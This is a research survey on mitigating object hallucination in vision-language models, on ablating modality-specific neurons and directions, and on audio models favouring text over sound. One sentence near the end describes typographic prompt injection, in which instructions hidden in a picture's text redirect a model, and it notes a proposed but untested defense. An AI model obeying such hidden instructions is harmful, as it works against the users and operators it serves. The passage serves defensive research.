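In *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate the language prior by running the model on 50 text prompts with no image content. They take the hidden states after the last layer, subtract their mean and apply PCA. The top five directions span the language-prior subspace, which is the same for every image.

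Their method, MGAP, then edits the last layer's hidden state $h$ each time the model is about to choose a token. If $Ph$ is the projection of $h$ onto the prior subspace, the edit is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\gamma\,\delta\,Ph, \qquad \gamma = \tanh(\lambda H), \qquad \delta = 1 - \cos(h, Ph)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are fixed settings. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\gamma$ is 0.78 when the model assigns equal probability to eight tokens, but only about 0.03 when it assigns 99% to one, so MGAP hardly corrects hallucinations that the model generates with high confidence.

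Zhuang and colleagues intend $\delta$ to be small when the prior agrees with the picture and large when they conflict. Their example is a banana: the prior helps when the banana is yellow and misleads when it is blue. But their own proof shows that $\cos(h, Ph)$ is just the length of the projection divided by the length of $h$. If we call this ratio $s$, the edit removes a vector of length

$$\alpha\,\gamma\,s(1-s)\,\|h\|$$

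This is largest when $s$ is one half and shrinks towards zero when the state lies almost entirely inside the prior subspace. The picture affects $s$ through $h$, but the formula doesn't compare the picture with the prior.

The meaning of the five directions also depends on the prompts. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that high-variance directions reflect the mix of examples used to compute them. With 50 prompts, the subspace could therefore capture differences in topic or wording as well as associations between objects.

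### HulluEdit: visual evidence first, then everything else

Lin and colleagues estimate new subspaces during each reply, in a single pass. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they take the visual tokens' hidden states from layer 26 of 32, give more weight to those that resemble the current hidden state, and keep the top eight directions as the visual-evidence subspace. They also store the hidden states of recent text tokens, remove the visual-evidence part, and keep the top five remaining directions as the anti-prior subspace.

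The last layer's hidden state then splits into a visual part $h_U$, an anti-prior part $h_P$ and a remainder $h_R$, all at right angles to one another. HulluEdit keeps the first and shrinks the other two:

$$h' = h_U + \frac{h_P}{1+\lambda_n+\lambda_p} + \frac{h_R}{1+\lambda_n}$$

Both strengths depend on shares of the squared length of $h$. If $v$ is the visual share and $p$ is the anti-prior share, then $\lambda_n = 0.6(1-v)/v$ and $\lambda_p = 0.26\,p/(1-p)$, each capped at 3.6. The edit takes place only if $v$ is below one threshold or $p$ is above another.

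For a state with $v = 0.2$ and $p = 0.3$, $\lambda_n$ is 2.4 and $\lambda_p$ is only 0.11. HulluEdit multiplies the anti-prior part by 0.28 and the remainder by 0.29, shrinking both almost equally. In such cases, the edit acts more as a relative boost to eight visual directions than as a removal of the prior. The anti-prior part matters more when it dominates the state.

The text directions may also contain more than the prior. A hidden state at the word "motorcycle" in a correct description contains information from the picture, and the method fully protects only the part inside the eight visual directions. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in a similar method, where faithful content can extend beyond the main faithful subspace.

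Lin and colleagues checked that their edit changed the visual part, $h_U$, by about 0.001 and the anti-prior part by about 10. The formula leaves $h_U$ unchanged by design, so this confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the edit preserves the model's information about the picture.

In GeoPID, later layers could mix the parts again, which limited the protection that orthogonality gave. MGAP and HulluEdit avoid this problem by editing the last layer. But the vocabulary matrix still combines the parts, so shrinking $h_P$ or $h_R$ can lower the score of a correct word even when $h_U$ stays the same.

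### Steering where the image matters

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, don't estimate a prior at all. Their method, TLVS, looks for tokens that depend on the image. The model first writes an answer to a prompt with an image. The researchers then feed it the same answer with and without the image and compare the probability of each token:

$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{p_t^{\text{with}}}{p_t^{\text{without}}}$$

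Here $p_t^{\text{with}}$ and $p_t^{\text{without}}$ are the probabilities of the answer's $t$-th token with and without the image, given the prompt and the answer up to that point. If "motorcycle" has a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.03 without it, $\Delta_t$ is 3.0. $\Delta_t$ is close to zero for most tokens, so averaging over a whole answer, as earlier methods did, dilutes the effect of the image.

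Zhang and colleagues take the 5% of tokens with the largest $|\Delta_t|$ and the 5% with the smallest. They compute the difference between the two groups' means for each example, then use PCA to combine the differences into one direction per layer. They refine these directions by gradient descent on answers in which people had corrected hallucinations, with penalties for changing the model's predictions or the directions too much.

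The labels measure visual grounding only roughly. Because they ignore the sign of $\Delta_t$, the image-dependent group includes words that the image made less likely. Object names probably dominate that group and grammatical words probably dominate the other, so the first estimate may partly encode the type of word. Refinement on corrected answers ties the directions more closely to accuracy, but it also means that TLVS learns from human labels, unlike MGAP and HulluEdit.

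TLVS adds the directions at every layer except the first and last (layers 1 to 30 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1 to 26 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B). At each step, it runs the model with and without the image and measures how far the two sets of next-token probabilities diverge. The steering strength rises smoothly from near zero to 1.5 as the divergence grows, and a cap lowers it when the model is confident. The second run roughly doubles the time per caption, from 3.3 to 6.8 seconds.

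This rule could miss the errors that the hypothesis predicts. If "backpack" is just as likely without the picture, the divergence may be small and TLVS will steer very little. However, Zhang and colleagues found that wrong objects received more steering on average than correct ones. The image may often change the predictions at these steps, but not enough to rule out the wrong word.

### Results against other methods

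The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. "Best other method" is the best score in the same paper from a competing method, such as contrastive decoding, fixed subspace removal or preference training.

| Method | Measure | No edit | Best other method | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGAP | POPE accuracy, adversarial | 80.2% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| MGAP | CHAIRi (lower is better) | 23.5% | 13.8% | 7.6% |
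| MGAP | AMBER Cover | 50.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| HulluEdit | POPE accuracy, adversarial | 77.6% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| HulluEdit | CHAIRi (lower is better) | 7.1% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| HulluEdit | AMBER Cover | 48.9% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| TLVS | POPE accuracy, adversarial | 81.8% | 84.0% | 87.9% |
| TLVS | CHAIRi (lower is better) | 12.8% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| TLVS | AMBER Cover | 50.3% | 52.1% | 51.8% |

Across papers, the unedited model's CHAIRi ranges from 7.1% to 23.5%, so their scores aren't comparable. Caption length explains part of the variation. Lin and colleagues stop captions at 64 tokens, and *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) shows that wrong objects become more common later in a caption.

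Gains on newer models were smaller by some measures. MGAP lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's CHAIRi only from 8.7 to 8.1%, though CHAIRs fell from 33.6 to 26.8%. HulluEdit lowered Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIRi from 6.2 to 6.0% and its CHAIRs from 15.6 to 13.2%. TLVS halved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's CHAIRs, from 24.0 to 12.0%, but raised its average POPE accuracy by only 0.4 points.

MGAP's best POPE accuracy on the random split, 90.6%, and its best on the adversarial split also come from different values of $\alpha$ or $\lambda$. The settings that do best on the adversarial split give 89.8% accuracy on the random split, less than a percentage point above the unedited model.

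None of the three papers compares its directions with random directions of equal effect. The results show that the edits reduce measured hallucination, but not that the directions represent the language prior or visual evidence.

### Better grounding or fewer objects

A caption that names fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), for example, an edit to attention heads reduced hallucination but also cut the average caption length from 61.1 to 29.6 words. Recall, the share of real objects that the captions named, fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

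Captions can name fewer objects without getting shorter, so checking their length isn't enough. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) studied four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained to prefer accurate descriptions. Their captions were about as long as the original model's (75 to 93 words, compared with 90) but named fewer kinds of object (2.1 to 2.8, compared with 3.2). Lee then made the original model stop earlier, by raising the score of the token that ends a reply, until its recall matched that of each trained version. For three of the four, this reproduced 58 to 86% of the reduction in CHAIRi. Matching the number of words instead reproduced at most 24%, so comparing captions of equal length would have hidden most of the effect of naming fewer objects. Counting wrong objects per 100 tokens, as *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*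 (2026) does, has the same weakness.

TLVS provides the best evidence that hallucination can fall without the model naming fewer objects. On LLaVA, it raised recall on CHAIR from 78.9% to 82.2% while reducing hallucination. The method with the closest CHAIRi score had a recall of only 59.7%. On Qwen2.5-VL, however, TLVS lowered recall from 86.7% to 83.9%, so some of the reduction in hallucination there may come from naming fewer objects.

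In tests with short captions, HulluEdit kept LLaVA's recall almost level, at about 54 to 54.5% compared with 54.6%, and its BLEU score against human captions fell only from 15.7 to 15.5. On AMBER, however, Cover fell by 1.9 points.

The evidence for MGAP is mixed. Cover rose on AMBER, but Zhuang and colleagues report neither caption length nor recall on CHAIR. Their precision and F1 scores (F1 combines precision with recall) imply a recall of about 60% for the unedited LLaVA and 70% with MGAP. The 60% is suspicious, because Lee measured about 80% for the same model, as did Zhang and colleagues. Instruction contrastive decoding, one of the methods MGAP is compared with, has an implied recall of about 81% and the same F1 as MGAP. MGAP makes fewer errors than that method but also names fewer of the objects in the image. On Qwen3-VL, implied recall fell from about 58% to 55% with MGAP.

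### Better perception or fewer yeses

POPE has a similar problem, because a model can score higher just by changing how readily it answers "yes". *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) shows this for visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which makes models say "yes" more often. On one set of questions, the share of "yes" answers rose from 39.2 to 46.4% and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. On another, where the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time, the share rose to 63.3% and accuracy fell by 2.9 points. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), adding the same constant to the score for "yes" on every question, regardless of the picture, gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.9% for the best contrastive method.

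The correct answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", so the published scores can be used to calculate how often each model answers "yes" correctly and incorrectly. These are the approximate rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split.

| Method | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when the object is absent |
|---|---|---|
| MGAP | 91% → 84% | 30% → 15% |
| HulluEdit | 86% → 88% | 31% → 23% |

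HulluEdit reduced false yeses without losing correct ones. A constant shift towards "no" can't do this, because it lowers both rates. MGAP lowered both, so part of its gain may come from such a shift. A single direction gives much of MGAP's improvement (82.7% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for five directions), which would also fit this explanation, because one direction in the last layer could simply separate "yes" from "no". Comparing MGAP with a constant shift tuned on the same questions would show how much of its gain the shift doesn't explain.

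### When the prior is right

Most bananas are yellow, so a model that can't see a banana's colour clearly is usually right to guess yellow. Removing such priors everywhere should therefore harm answers about ordinary pictures. Zhuang and colleagues cite VCD as evidence, because in their tests it lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 1.3 to 2.0 points on all three POPE splits. But Lin and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by about half a point on all three, so the VCD results are weak evidence of harm.

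Removing the gates from the three methods gives better evidence. Without its uncertainty gate, MGAP reached 98.4% precision on POPE's random split, but LLaVA recognised only about 74% of the objects that were present, compared with 85% with the gate and nearly 90% with no edit. Without its gate, HulluEdit had a CHAIRi of 7.7%, worse than the unedited model's 7.1%. TLVS at a fixed strength lowered AMBER Cover from 50.3% to 44.5%, and adapting the strength to each token raised it to 51.8%.

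Gates help partly because they make fewer edits, so the effect of their timing has to be tested separately. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares an uncertainty-based gate with a static one that acts equally often. CHAIRs was 53.0% for the unedited model, 30.5% with the static gate and 29.0% with the uncertainty gate. Better timing therefore accounted for only 1.5 points of this method's 24-point improvement.

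Only HulluEdit has results on general benchmarks. On MM-Vet, whose questions combine several abilities, it raised LLaVA's score from 23.6 to 28.5. On MME, LLaVA's scores rose for the existence, position and colour of objects, but its counting score fell from 118.3 to 105.0. Lin and colleagues suggest that information about the number of objects lies in the remainder $h_R$, which HulluEdit shrinks even though $h_R$ isn't part of the estimated prior. The counting score may therefore have fallen because HulluEdit removed visual information rather than common knowledge.

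*Seeing is Believing* (2026) tests its correction on photographs of rare but real scenes, such as a black swan, where the prior gives the wrong answer. It also tests the correction separately on two reasoning benchmarks and two general vision benchmarks. A more direct test would ask for the banana's colour in matched pictures of a yellow banana, a blue banana and a banana photographed in black and white. A method that suppresses the prior only when it conflicts with the image should improve the answer for the blue banana and leave the other two answers unchanged.

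## Which abilities fail when a modality's directions are removed

HulluEdit reduced hallucination but also lowered a counting score, which suggests that the directions it shrank carried some information about number. Other researchers look for such losses on purpose. They remove a direction, run the model on several tasks, and infer the direction's role from the abilities that fail.

Inferring that an ability depends on the removed directions requires selective damage, meaning that the ability gets worse while comparable control abilities hold. Suppose an edit lowers a model's accuracy at reading signs from 80% to 30%. If counting also falls, from 90% to 35%, the edit may have damaged the model generally. If counting stays at 90%, reading signs depends on something the edit removed that counting doesn't need.

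A control task can't reveal much lost information if the model was already guessing on it before the edit. If the target task is harder than the control, it may also fail first under any kind of damage. A double dissociation addresses this difference in difficulty by adding a second edit that damages the control task but spares the target.

*Process then Retrieve* (2026) removed the 20 attention heads that contributed most to vision. The share of captions that an AI judge accepted fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%. The model evidently needed these heads more for describing pictures than for answering questions, so "vision heads" is too broad a name for them.

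### Neurons chosen by modality

Early work on modality-specific components studied neurons, the units in a feed-forward network's middle layer. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts them by the tokens that activate them. Visual neurons respond mainly to image tokens, text neurons to words, and multimodal neurons to both. One multimodal neuron, for example, responds to doughnuts in a picture and to the text about them. But a neuron's activity doesn't show which abilities the model would lose if that neuron were removed.

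Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MINER* by setting the outputs of selected neurons to zero. They scored every feed-forward neuron separately on text, image, video and sound tokens, using measures such as average and maximum activation, and then selected about 2% of the neurons. The table gives results for Qwen2-VL with two sets of neurons, each selected using different data. Caption scores measure similarity to a reference caption, and the other scores are accuracies.

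| Task | No neurons off | Neurons chosen on captions off | Neurons chosen on text and video questions off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Questions about text in pictures | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Questions about videos | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Text-only questions (MMLU) | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Switching off a random 2% of neurons had no effect in a test on questions about text in pictures, so the chosen neurons matter. But they aren't necessarily modality-specific, because the set in the last column damaged every task, including one with no picture. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy on the text-only questions fell from 0.40 to 0.01 or lower whichever set Huang and colleagues switched off. Guessing among four options would score 0.25, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

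Removing the neurons chosen on caption data comes closer to selective damage, but the losses depend on the task rather than the modality. Captioning scores collapsed, while scores on questions about videos didn't fall. Scores fell 17 points on text-only questions and 10 on questions about text in pictures. The caption data used one fixed prompt, so some of these neurons may handle that prompt or the style of reply it calls for.

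Each set also combined neurons chosen for text, images and the other inputs, so switching it off couldn't isolate the effect of one modality. A better test would be to switch off only the image neurons and check whether the model can still answer text-only questions. The size of the set also matters, since switching off 1% of neurons had little effect but switching off 5% nearly destroyed the model's performance.

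In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the sets of neurons themselves. They asked for the same fact about a person or object in three ways: with the name but no picture, with a picture and a reference to "the person in the photo", and with both the picture and the name. For each version, they ranked neurons by how much each one raised the answer's score.

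In InstructBLIP, the text and visual sets overlapped by only 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The visual set and the set for both inputs overlapped by about 0.93. Adding a picture therefore changed which neurons contributed most, even when the name was still in the prompt. The separation was weaker in Qwen-VL, where the text and visual sets overlapped by about 0.3.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the models store the same knowledge in separate pathways, but their edits show that the pathways are less separate than the overlaps suggest. They changed facts by adjusting the output weights of one set at a time, and tested each new fact with and without a picture.

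| Model | Neurons edited | New fact given, text only | New fact given, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Text set | 88.7% | 60.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Visual set | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Text set | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Visual set | 63.9% | 88.5% |

Editing only the visual set of neurons changed text-only answers almost as often as editing the text set did. Two sets of top-ranked neurons can overlap little and still affect the same answers, because every neuron writes to the same residual stream.

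Single neurons may also be the wrong unit to remove. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that ablating subspaces in artificial recurrent networks has selective effects, even though the division of functions isn't visible in individual units. This is one reason to remove directions, which can spread over many neurons.

### Removing the directions for reading text in pictures

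Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, look for the directions that vision-language models use to read. They start with first-person photographs that contain signs, labels and screens, and make a copy of each with the text painted out. At each layer $\ell$, they subtract one hidden state from the other:

$$\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{original}} - h_\ell^{\text{painted out}}$$

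The rest of the scene is the same in both, so the difference should mostly reflect the text. They apply PCA to the differences from 315 photographs and ablate the top few directions in every token, while the model processes the prompt and while it writes its reply. At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first direction accounts for 72.9% of the variation in the differences.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on other photographs with text and on three visual tasks that don't require reading. Steinberg and Gal list some of the reading figures below a baseline accuracy, but these figures are consistent with their other results only if they are losses in accuracy, so the table treats them as losses.

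| Model | Layers | Directions removed | Reading | Counting | Spatial relations | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17–19 | 5 | −56.2 | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19 | 5 | −74.4 | +2.9 | −3.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 5 | −31.4 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 3 | −38.6 | +4.3 | −13.2 | −12.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 1 | −68.0 | −9.7 | −44.2 | −22.0 |
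| InternVL3.5-4B | 19–22 | 5 | −73.2 | −0.5 | −3.7 | +1.0 |

The damage was clearly selective in Qwen3-VL-4B, which lost more than half of its reading accuracy while no other score fell by more than 2 points. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the same edit also lowered the score on general questions by 14 points, so those directions carried other information too. The effect also depends on the layer. Removing five directions only at layer 18 of the 4-billion-parameter model lowered its score on general questions by 13 points, while the same edit at layer 17 lowered it by 1.

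Steinberg and Gal conclude that InternVL3.5 can't separate reading from general vision, because removing directions at layers 2 and 3 harmed all the tasks. They connect this to the model's design, which supplies all the visual features at the first layer, unlike Qwen3-VL's. They use InternVL's later layers as a control, expecting edits there to have little effect. But removing five directions at layers 19 to 22 lowered the reading score by 73.2 points and no other score by more than 3.7. This is the most selective result in the table, and it suggests that reading does become separable in InternVL, but at later layers than those where Steinberg and Gal looked for it.

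Flaws in how the text was painted out are unlikely to explain the results. Removing the directions found with two inpainting models and a simple blur lowered reading scores by 64.2 to 69.6 points. When Steinberg and Gal painted out similar-sized regions without text, removing the resulting directions lowered scores by only 0.1 points. However, they don't report matching how large a change the two edits made.

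Removing the directions also impaired reading of other kinds of text, though unevenly. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it lowered accuracy by up to 30.8 points on OCRBench, a mixed reading test, and 22.0 points on infographics. Phi-4 lost only 4.0 points on OCRBench. Each figure is the largest loss at any layer, with the layer chosen separately for each dataset, so these results overstate how well a fixed edit would transfer.

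Trouble writing the answer could also explain the reading losses. The edit changes text tokens as well as image tokens, and the directions it removes could encode the words themselves. The model might then read a sign correctly but fail to reproduce it. To test this, one could ask the edited model to copy an unusual word from a written prompt.

### Whether reading interferes with counting

Removing directions that carry text information improved counting in four of the five models. The largest gain was in Qwen3-VL-4B, where removing three directions at layers 16 to 20 raised accuracy from 91.4% to 98.3%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that text information competes with other visual information for space in the residual stream, so removing it lets the model count more accurately.

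A second experiment supports these findings. It switched off the 93 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that attended more to text regions than to the background. Reading scores fell by 8.2 points and counting scores rose by 5.0. Switching off 93 random heads lowered counting scores by an average of 6.8 points, so the gain isn't a general effect of removing heads.

Counting did not improve more as reading got worse, although one might expect it to if interference were the whole explanation. Removing one direction at layers 16 to 20 caused the largest loss of reading, 86.1 points, and slightly lowered counting. Removing five directions at layers 17 to 19 produced the 4.3-point gain in counting, but removing them at layer 20 as well turned that gain into an 18.5-point loss. The extra edit may have damaged information that counting needs, which would hide any further benefit, but the results don't show this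 directly.

Some of the gains are also uncertain. Steinberg and Gal list the counting results for 12 edits in two places, and the two lists disagree on nine of them, by up to 5.6 points. Removing three directions at layers 17 to 20 raised counting by 2.1 points in one list and lowered it by 3.5 in the other. The 6.9-point gain is the same in both, but it is the best of 14 edits.

Text could interfere by competing with counting inside the model, but some of the counting pictures may also contain misleading words or numbers. If so, removing the ability to read would help for the same reason as covering up that text. Testing the edit on pictures without text would separate these explanations. The evidence better supports the conclusion that counting doesn't need the directions that reading depends on.

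Typographic prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in a picture's text. Steinberg and Gal propose defending against it by monitoring or editing the layers involved in reading, but they didn't test the edit on attacks.

### An image–text axis in text-only reasoning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, test whether models reason about space from words alone using a direction that separates images from text. They compute this direction, which they call the vision-language axis, as the difference between the mean text and image vectors, then remove some or all of each hidden state's component along it.

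Their main test compares two text-only tasks. In "navigate", the model follows movements described in words, and in "boolean expressions", it works out whether a logical expression is true. If $\Delta$ is the accuracy after the edit minus the accuracy before it, the damage difference is

$$DD = \Delta_{\text{control}} - \Delta_{\text{spatial}}$$

Removing the axis at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on the navigate task by 27.6 points and raised it on the boolean expressions task by 5.6, a damage difference of 33.2 points. Chameleon's image and text states are nearly at right angles, but its text states still have a small component along the axis, and that component affects the answers. In a separate test over layers 0 to 7, removing the axis gave a damage difference of 15.2 points, while removing equally large components along random directions gave −1.9 on average.

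Zhang and colleagues call this a double dissociation, although they don't pair it with an edit that harms logic and spares spatial reasoning. The damage difference can also be positive when an edit damages nothing. In Chameleon-30B, they built another axis from the contrast between navigate and boolean expressions and tested it on five other tasks. The difference was +6.3 points, almost all of it from improvements on the two controls. The three spatial tasks changed by only 0.0, −1.2 and +0.4.

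Chameleon-7B's low starting scores are also a problem. Before the edit, it scored about 41% on navigate and 39% on boolean expressions, though both tasks have only two possible answers. After the edit, its navigate score fell to about 14%. As with ViGoRL, missing information alone can't explain a score so far below chance, so the edit must also have changed which answers the model gave or whether it gave a usable one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shifts in the kinds of answers explain part of such changes.

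Better evidence comes from tests of Qwen3-VL-8B on tasks with four answer options. The perspective-taking questions describe a scene in words and require the model to work out how it would look from another position.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking, easier | 59.3% | 27.3% |
| Perspective taking, harder | 68.7% | 26.0% |
| Recalling colours and materials | 100.0% | 96.0% |
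| Tracking colours through 3 changes | 100.0% | 79.3% |
| Tracking colours through 12 changes | 96.0% | 44.0% |

Accuracy on perspective taking fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, though the model still gave complete answers. Removing random directions changed these scores by at most 4 points. The model recalled colours and materials from a description almost as well as before, so the axis doesn't carry everything visual. But the model also got worse at remembering which colour each object had after a series of repaintings, so the axis isn't purely spatial either.

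In Qwen3-VL-32B, the same kind of edit lowered accuracy at recalling colours and materials from 100% to 29%, but lowered accuracy on a logic task about who is lying only from 58% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the reasoning "vision-shaped" rather than spatial.

The evidence only partly supports the name's implication that the information comes from visual training. An axis from Qwen2.5-VL also gave a damage difference of 18.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B, the text-only model from the same family. That model's reasoning must already have depended on a direction that separates images from text, even though it had never processed an image. Visual training may have strengthened this dependence, as Zhang and colleagues argue.

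They argue that multimodal training introduced the dependence in Chameleon, because Chameleon's axis had almost no effect in the text-only LLaMA-7B. This comparison is weaker because Chameleon learned from images and text from the start, so a direction in its activation space may not correspond to anything in LLaMA's.

### Why the axis seemed inert in Chameleon-30B

Zhang and colleagues first estimated Chameleon's axis from its embedding table by taking the difference between the average row for words and the average row for image codes. Removing this direction had a large effect in the 7-billion-parameter model but none in the 30-billion-parameter one, whichever layers they edited. Removing more than the full component didn't help, and very strong edits damaged both tasks.

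None of the seven methods tried, including probes and subspaces of up to 200 directions, had a selective effect. One method used the model's hidden states, but took them from sequences of 16 random image codes instead of real pictures. Its direction had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. The researchers concluded that spatial reasoning in the larger model was separate from the difference between images and text.

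A later estimate overturned that conclusion. They passed 50 photographs through Chameleon's own image tokenizer and placed the resulting codes in a full sequence with text. They then took the difference between the mean hidden states at text and image positions in each layer. Removing this axis at layers 12 to 23 gave a very different result:

| Task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | 57.6% | 24.0% | −33.6 points |
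| Boolean expressions | 55.6% | 55.2% | −0.4 points |

The damage difference was 33.2 points, which happens to match the result for the smaller model. Editing layers 24 to 35 produced no difference, but editing layers 36 to 47 produced one of about 22 points.

The earlier edits had removed other directions. The new axis had a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the one from the embedding table and 0.56 with the one from random codes. Suppose a hidden state carries a signal of size $s$ along the right direction $v$, and an edit ablates a different direction $w$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between them. The component of the signal that remains along $v$ is

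$$s\,v\cdot\big(v - (w\cdot v)\,w\big) = s(1-c^2)$$

With $c = 0.56$, 69% of the signal remains, and with $c = 0.01$, almost all of it remains. Editing along a poorly estimated direction can therefore leave the model's answers unchanged even if those answers depend on the difference between images and text.

The damage difference also depends on what the image contains. When Zhang and colleagues replaced photographs with images of random pixels, the difference at layers 12 to 23 was only 12.0 points. Random pixels pass through the normal image pathway but don't contain the objects and scenes that the model learned to represent.

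The new result shows that the axis affects the model's behavior, but its role in spatial reasoning is less certain. The Navigate score again fell far below chance. The Boolean expressions score started close to chance (50%), so even a complete loss of logical ability might have lowered it by only about 5 points. A control task on which Chameleon-30B scored well before the edit would be much more informative.

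*MoGround* (2026) shows another way to avoid concluding that a site is unused just because removing a direction there fails. It studies questions that a model answers correctly from the image alone but wrongly when also given a caption. At the last token, removing the direction found by a probe or features from a sparse autoencoder did no better than removing random ones. But replacing the whole hidden state with the one from the image-only run corrected 93.5% of the errors, compared with 24.3% when the replacement came from another question.

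The last token's state therefore contained enough information to correct the answer, even though the researchers hadn't found a shared direction that would do it. Replacing the whole state is an imprecise test, because it may copy an answer already computed in the image-only run, but it is still a useful check before concluding that a layer has no role.

### Broad damage in BAGEL

BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, shows the opposite problem. It has separate pathways for the two tasks, but they share the later language-model layers. Zhang and colleagues halved each hidden state's component along one image–text direction in the generation pathway at layers 21 to 27. The damage difference was 16.8 points.

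A further test removed subspaces of up to 32 directions, found by applying PCA to the difference between each example's mean text and image states. This lowered accuracy on the control tasks by 56 to 74 points, which was 16.7 to 39.0 points more than on the spatial tasks.

If they had tested only spatial tasks, they could easily have mistaken a large effect on spatial reasoning for evidence of a spatial subspace. Removing the first principal component alone was enough to cause the collapse. The directions of greatest variation may carry information that almost every task uses. Averaging the differences instead gave a more selective direction, whose average cosine similarity with the first principal component was only 0.42.

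The choice of images may explain part of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues built the single direction from photographs but list random-pixel images as the source for their PCA subspaces. In Chameleon-30B, photographs had given a much stronger and more selective axis than random-pixel images did, so the subspaces in BAGEL may also have been poor estimates. Rebuilding them from the same photographs would show how much of the damage comes from removing more directions.

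Even the single direction isn't very selective. At the same strength, accuracy on navigate fell from 58.0 to 3.6%, but average accuracy on the control tasks also fell, from 77.6 to 44.0%, and accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell by 53.6 points. The damage difference is positive because accuracy fell more on spatial reasoning than on the controls, but the model lost so much of its other ability that this isn't clear evidence of a spatial direction. Comparing weaker edits that leave the controls almost intact would be a fairer test.

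## Making audio-language models rely more on sound

Audio-language models, which take recordings as well as text, also tend to favour text when the two disagree. If a speaker mentions three cats but the prompt includes a faulty transcript with "five", the model may answer "five" even when told to trust the recording. This can happen in ordinary use when someone corrects a mistake aloud but the conversation history still contains it.

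### How often models follow a wrong transcript

*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) measures this tendency with ALME, a benchmark of 57,602 conflicts between audio and text in eight languages. Each item pairs a real recording with a transcript that differs from it in one number, adjective, time or negation. The prompt includes a warning that the transcript may be wrong, an instruction to answer from the audio, and two answer choices. The Text Dominance Ratio is the share of valid answers that match the transcript.

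For two older commercial models, Billa also replaced the recording with a transcript made by the speech recogniser Whisper, so the models had to choose between two conflicting texts. This comparison used only the 53,747 items in which Whisper had transcribed the key element correctly.

| Model | Followed the wrong transcript over the recording | Followed the wrong transcript over a correct one | Correct from the recording alone |
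|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 1.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| Ultravox | 48.8% | Not tested | 82.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | Not tested | 77.9% |

Gemini got only 2.8% of items wrong from the recording alone, so mishearing explains little of its 16.6%. The figures for the two open-weight models are harder to interpret. Qwen2-Audio got 22.8% of items wrong from a transcript alone, so its 63.2% includes ordinary mistakes as well as a preference for text.

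Results also vary by language. Gemini followed the transcript on 8.1% of English items and 31.8% of Chinese ones, while Qwen2-Audio followed it on 69.2% of English items and 56.2% of Chinese ones.

On English and Japanese items, a prompt describing the transcript as deliberately corrupted lowered Gemini's ratio from 19.0% to 3.8%. Telling Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering raised the ratio to 33.0%. But with only two options, a model told that the transcript is wrong can pick the other answer without using the audio. Repeating the test with a silent recording would show how much of the improvement comes from this shortcut.

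The same problem affects Billa's fine-tuning experiment with Ultravox. Training the language model on conflicts lowered its ratio from 49.4% to 25.5%, but its accuracy from the recording alone fell from 80.1% to 56.3%, close to chance. Only the conflict prompts include a warning about the transcript, so the model may have learned to reject the transcript's answer whenever the warning appears. Training only the adapter that connects the audio encoder to the language model raised the ratio to 75.9%.

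### Whether the recording supports the right answer

*Beyond Text Following* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with and without the contradictory text to see whether they fail to extract the answer from the audio or extract it but follow the text anyway. On 64.1% of conflict items, the models favoured the recording's answer without the text and the text's answer with it. As with images and stored knowledge, the evidence was often available but didn't determine the answer. Emotion was an exception. Even without the text, the models identified the speaker's emotion correctly only 48.9% of the time, which limits how much relying more on sound could help.

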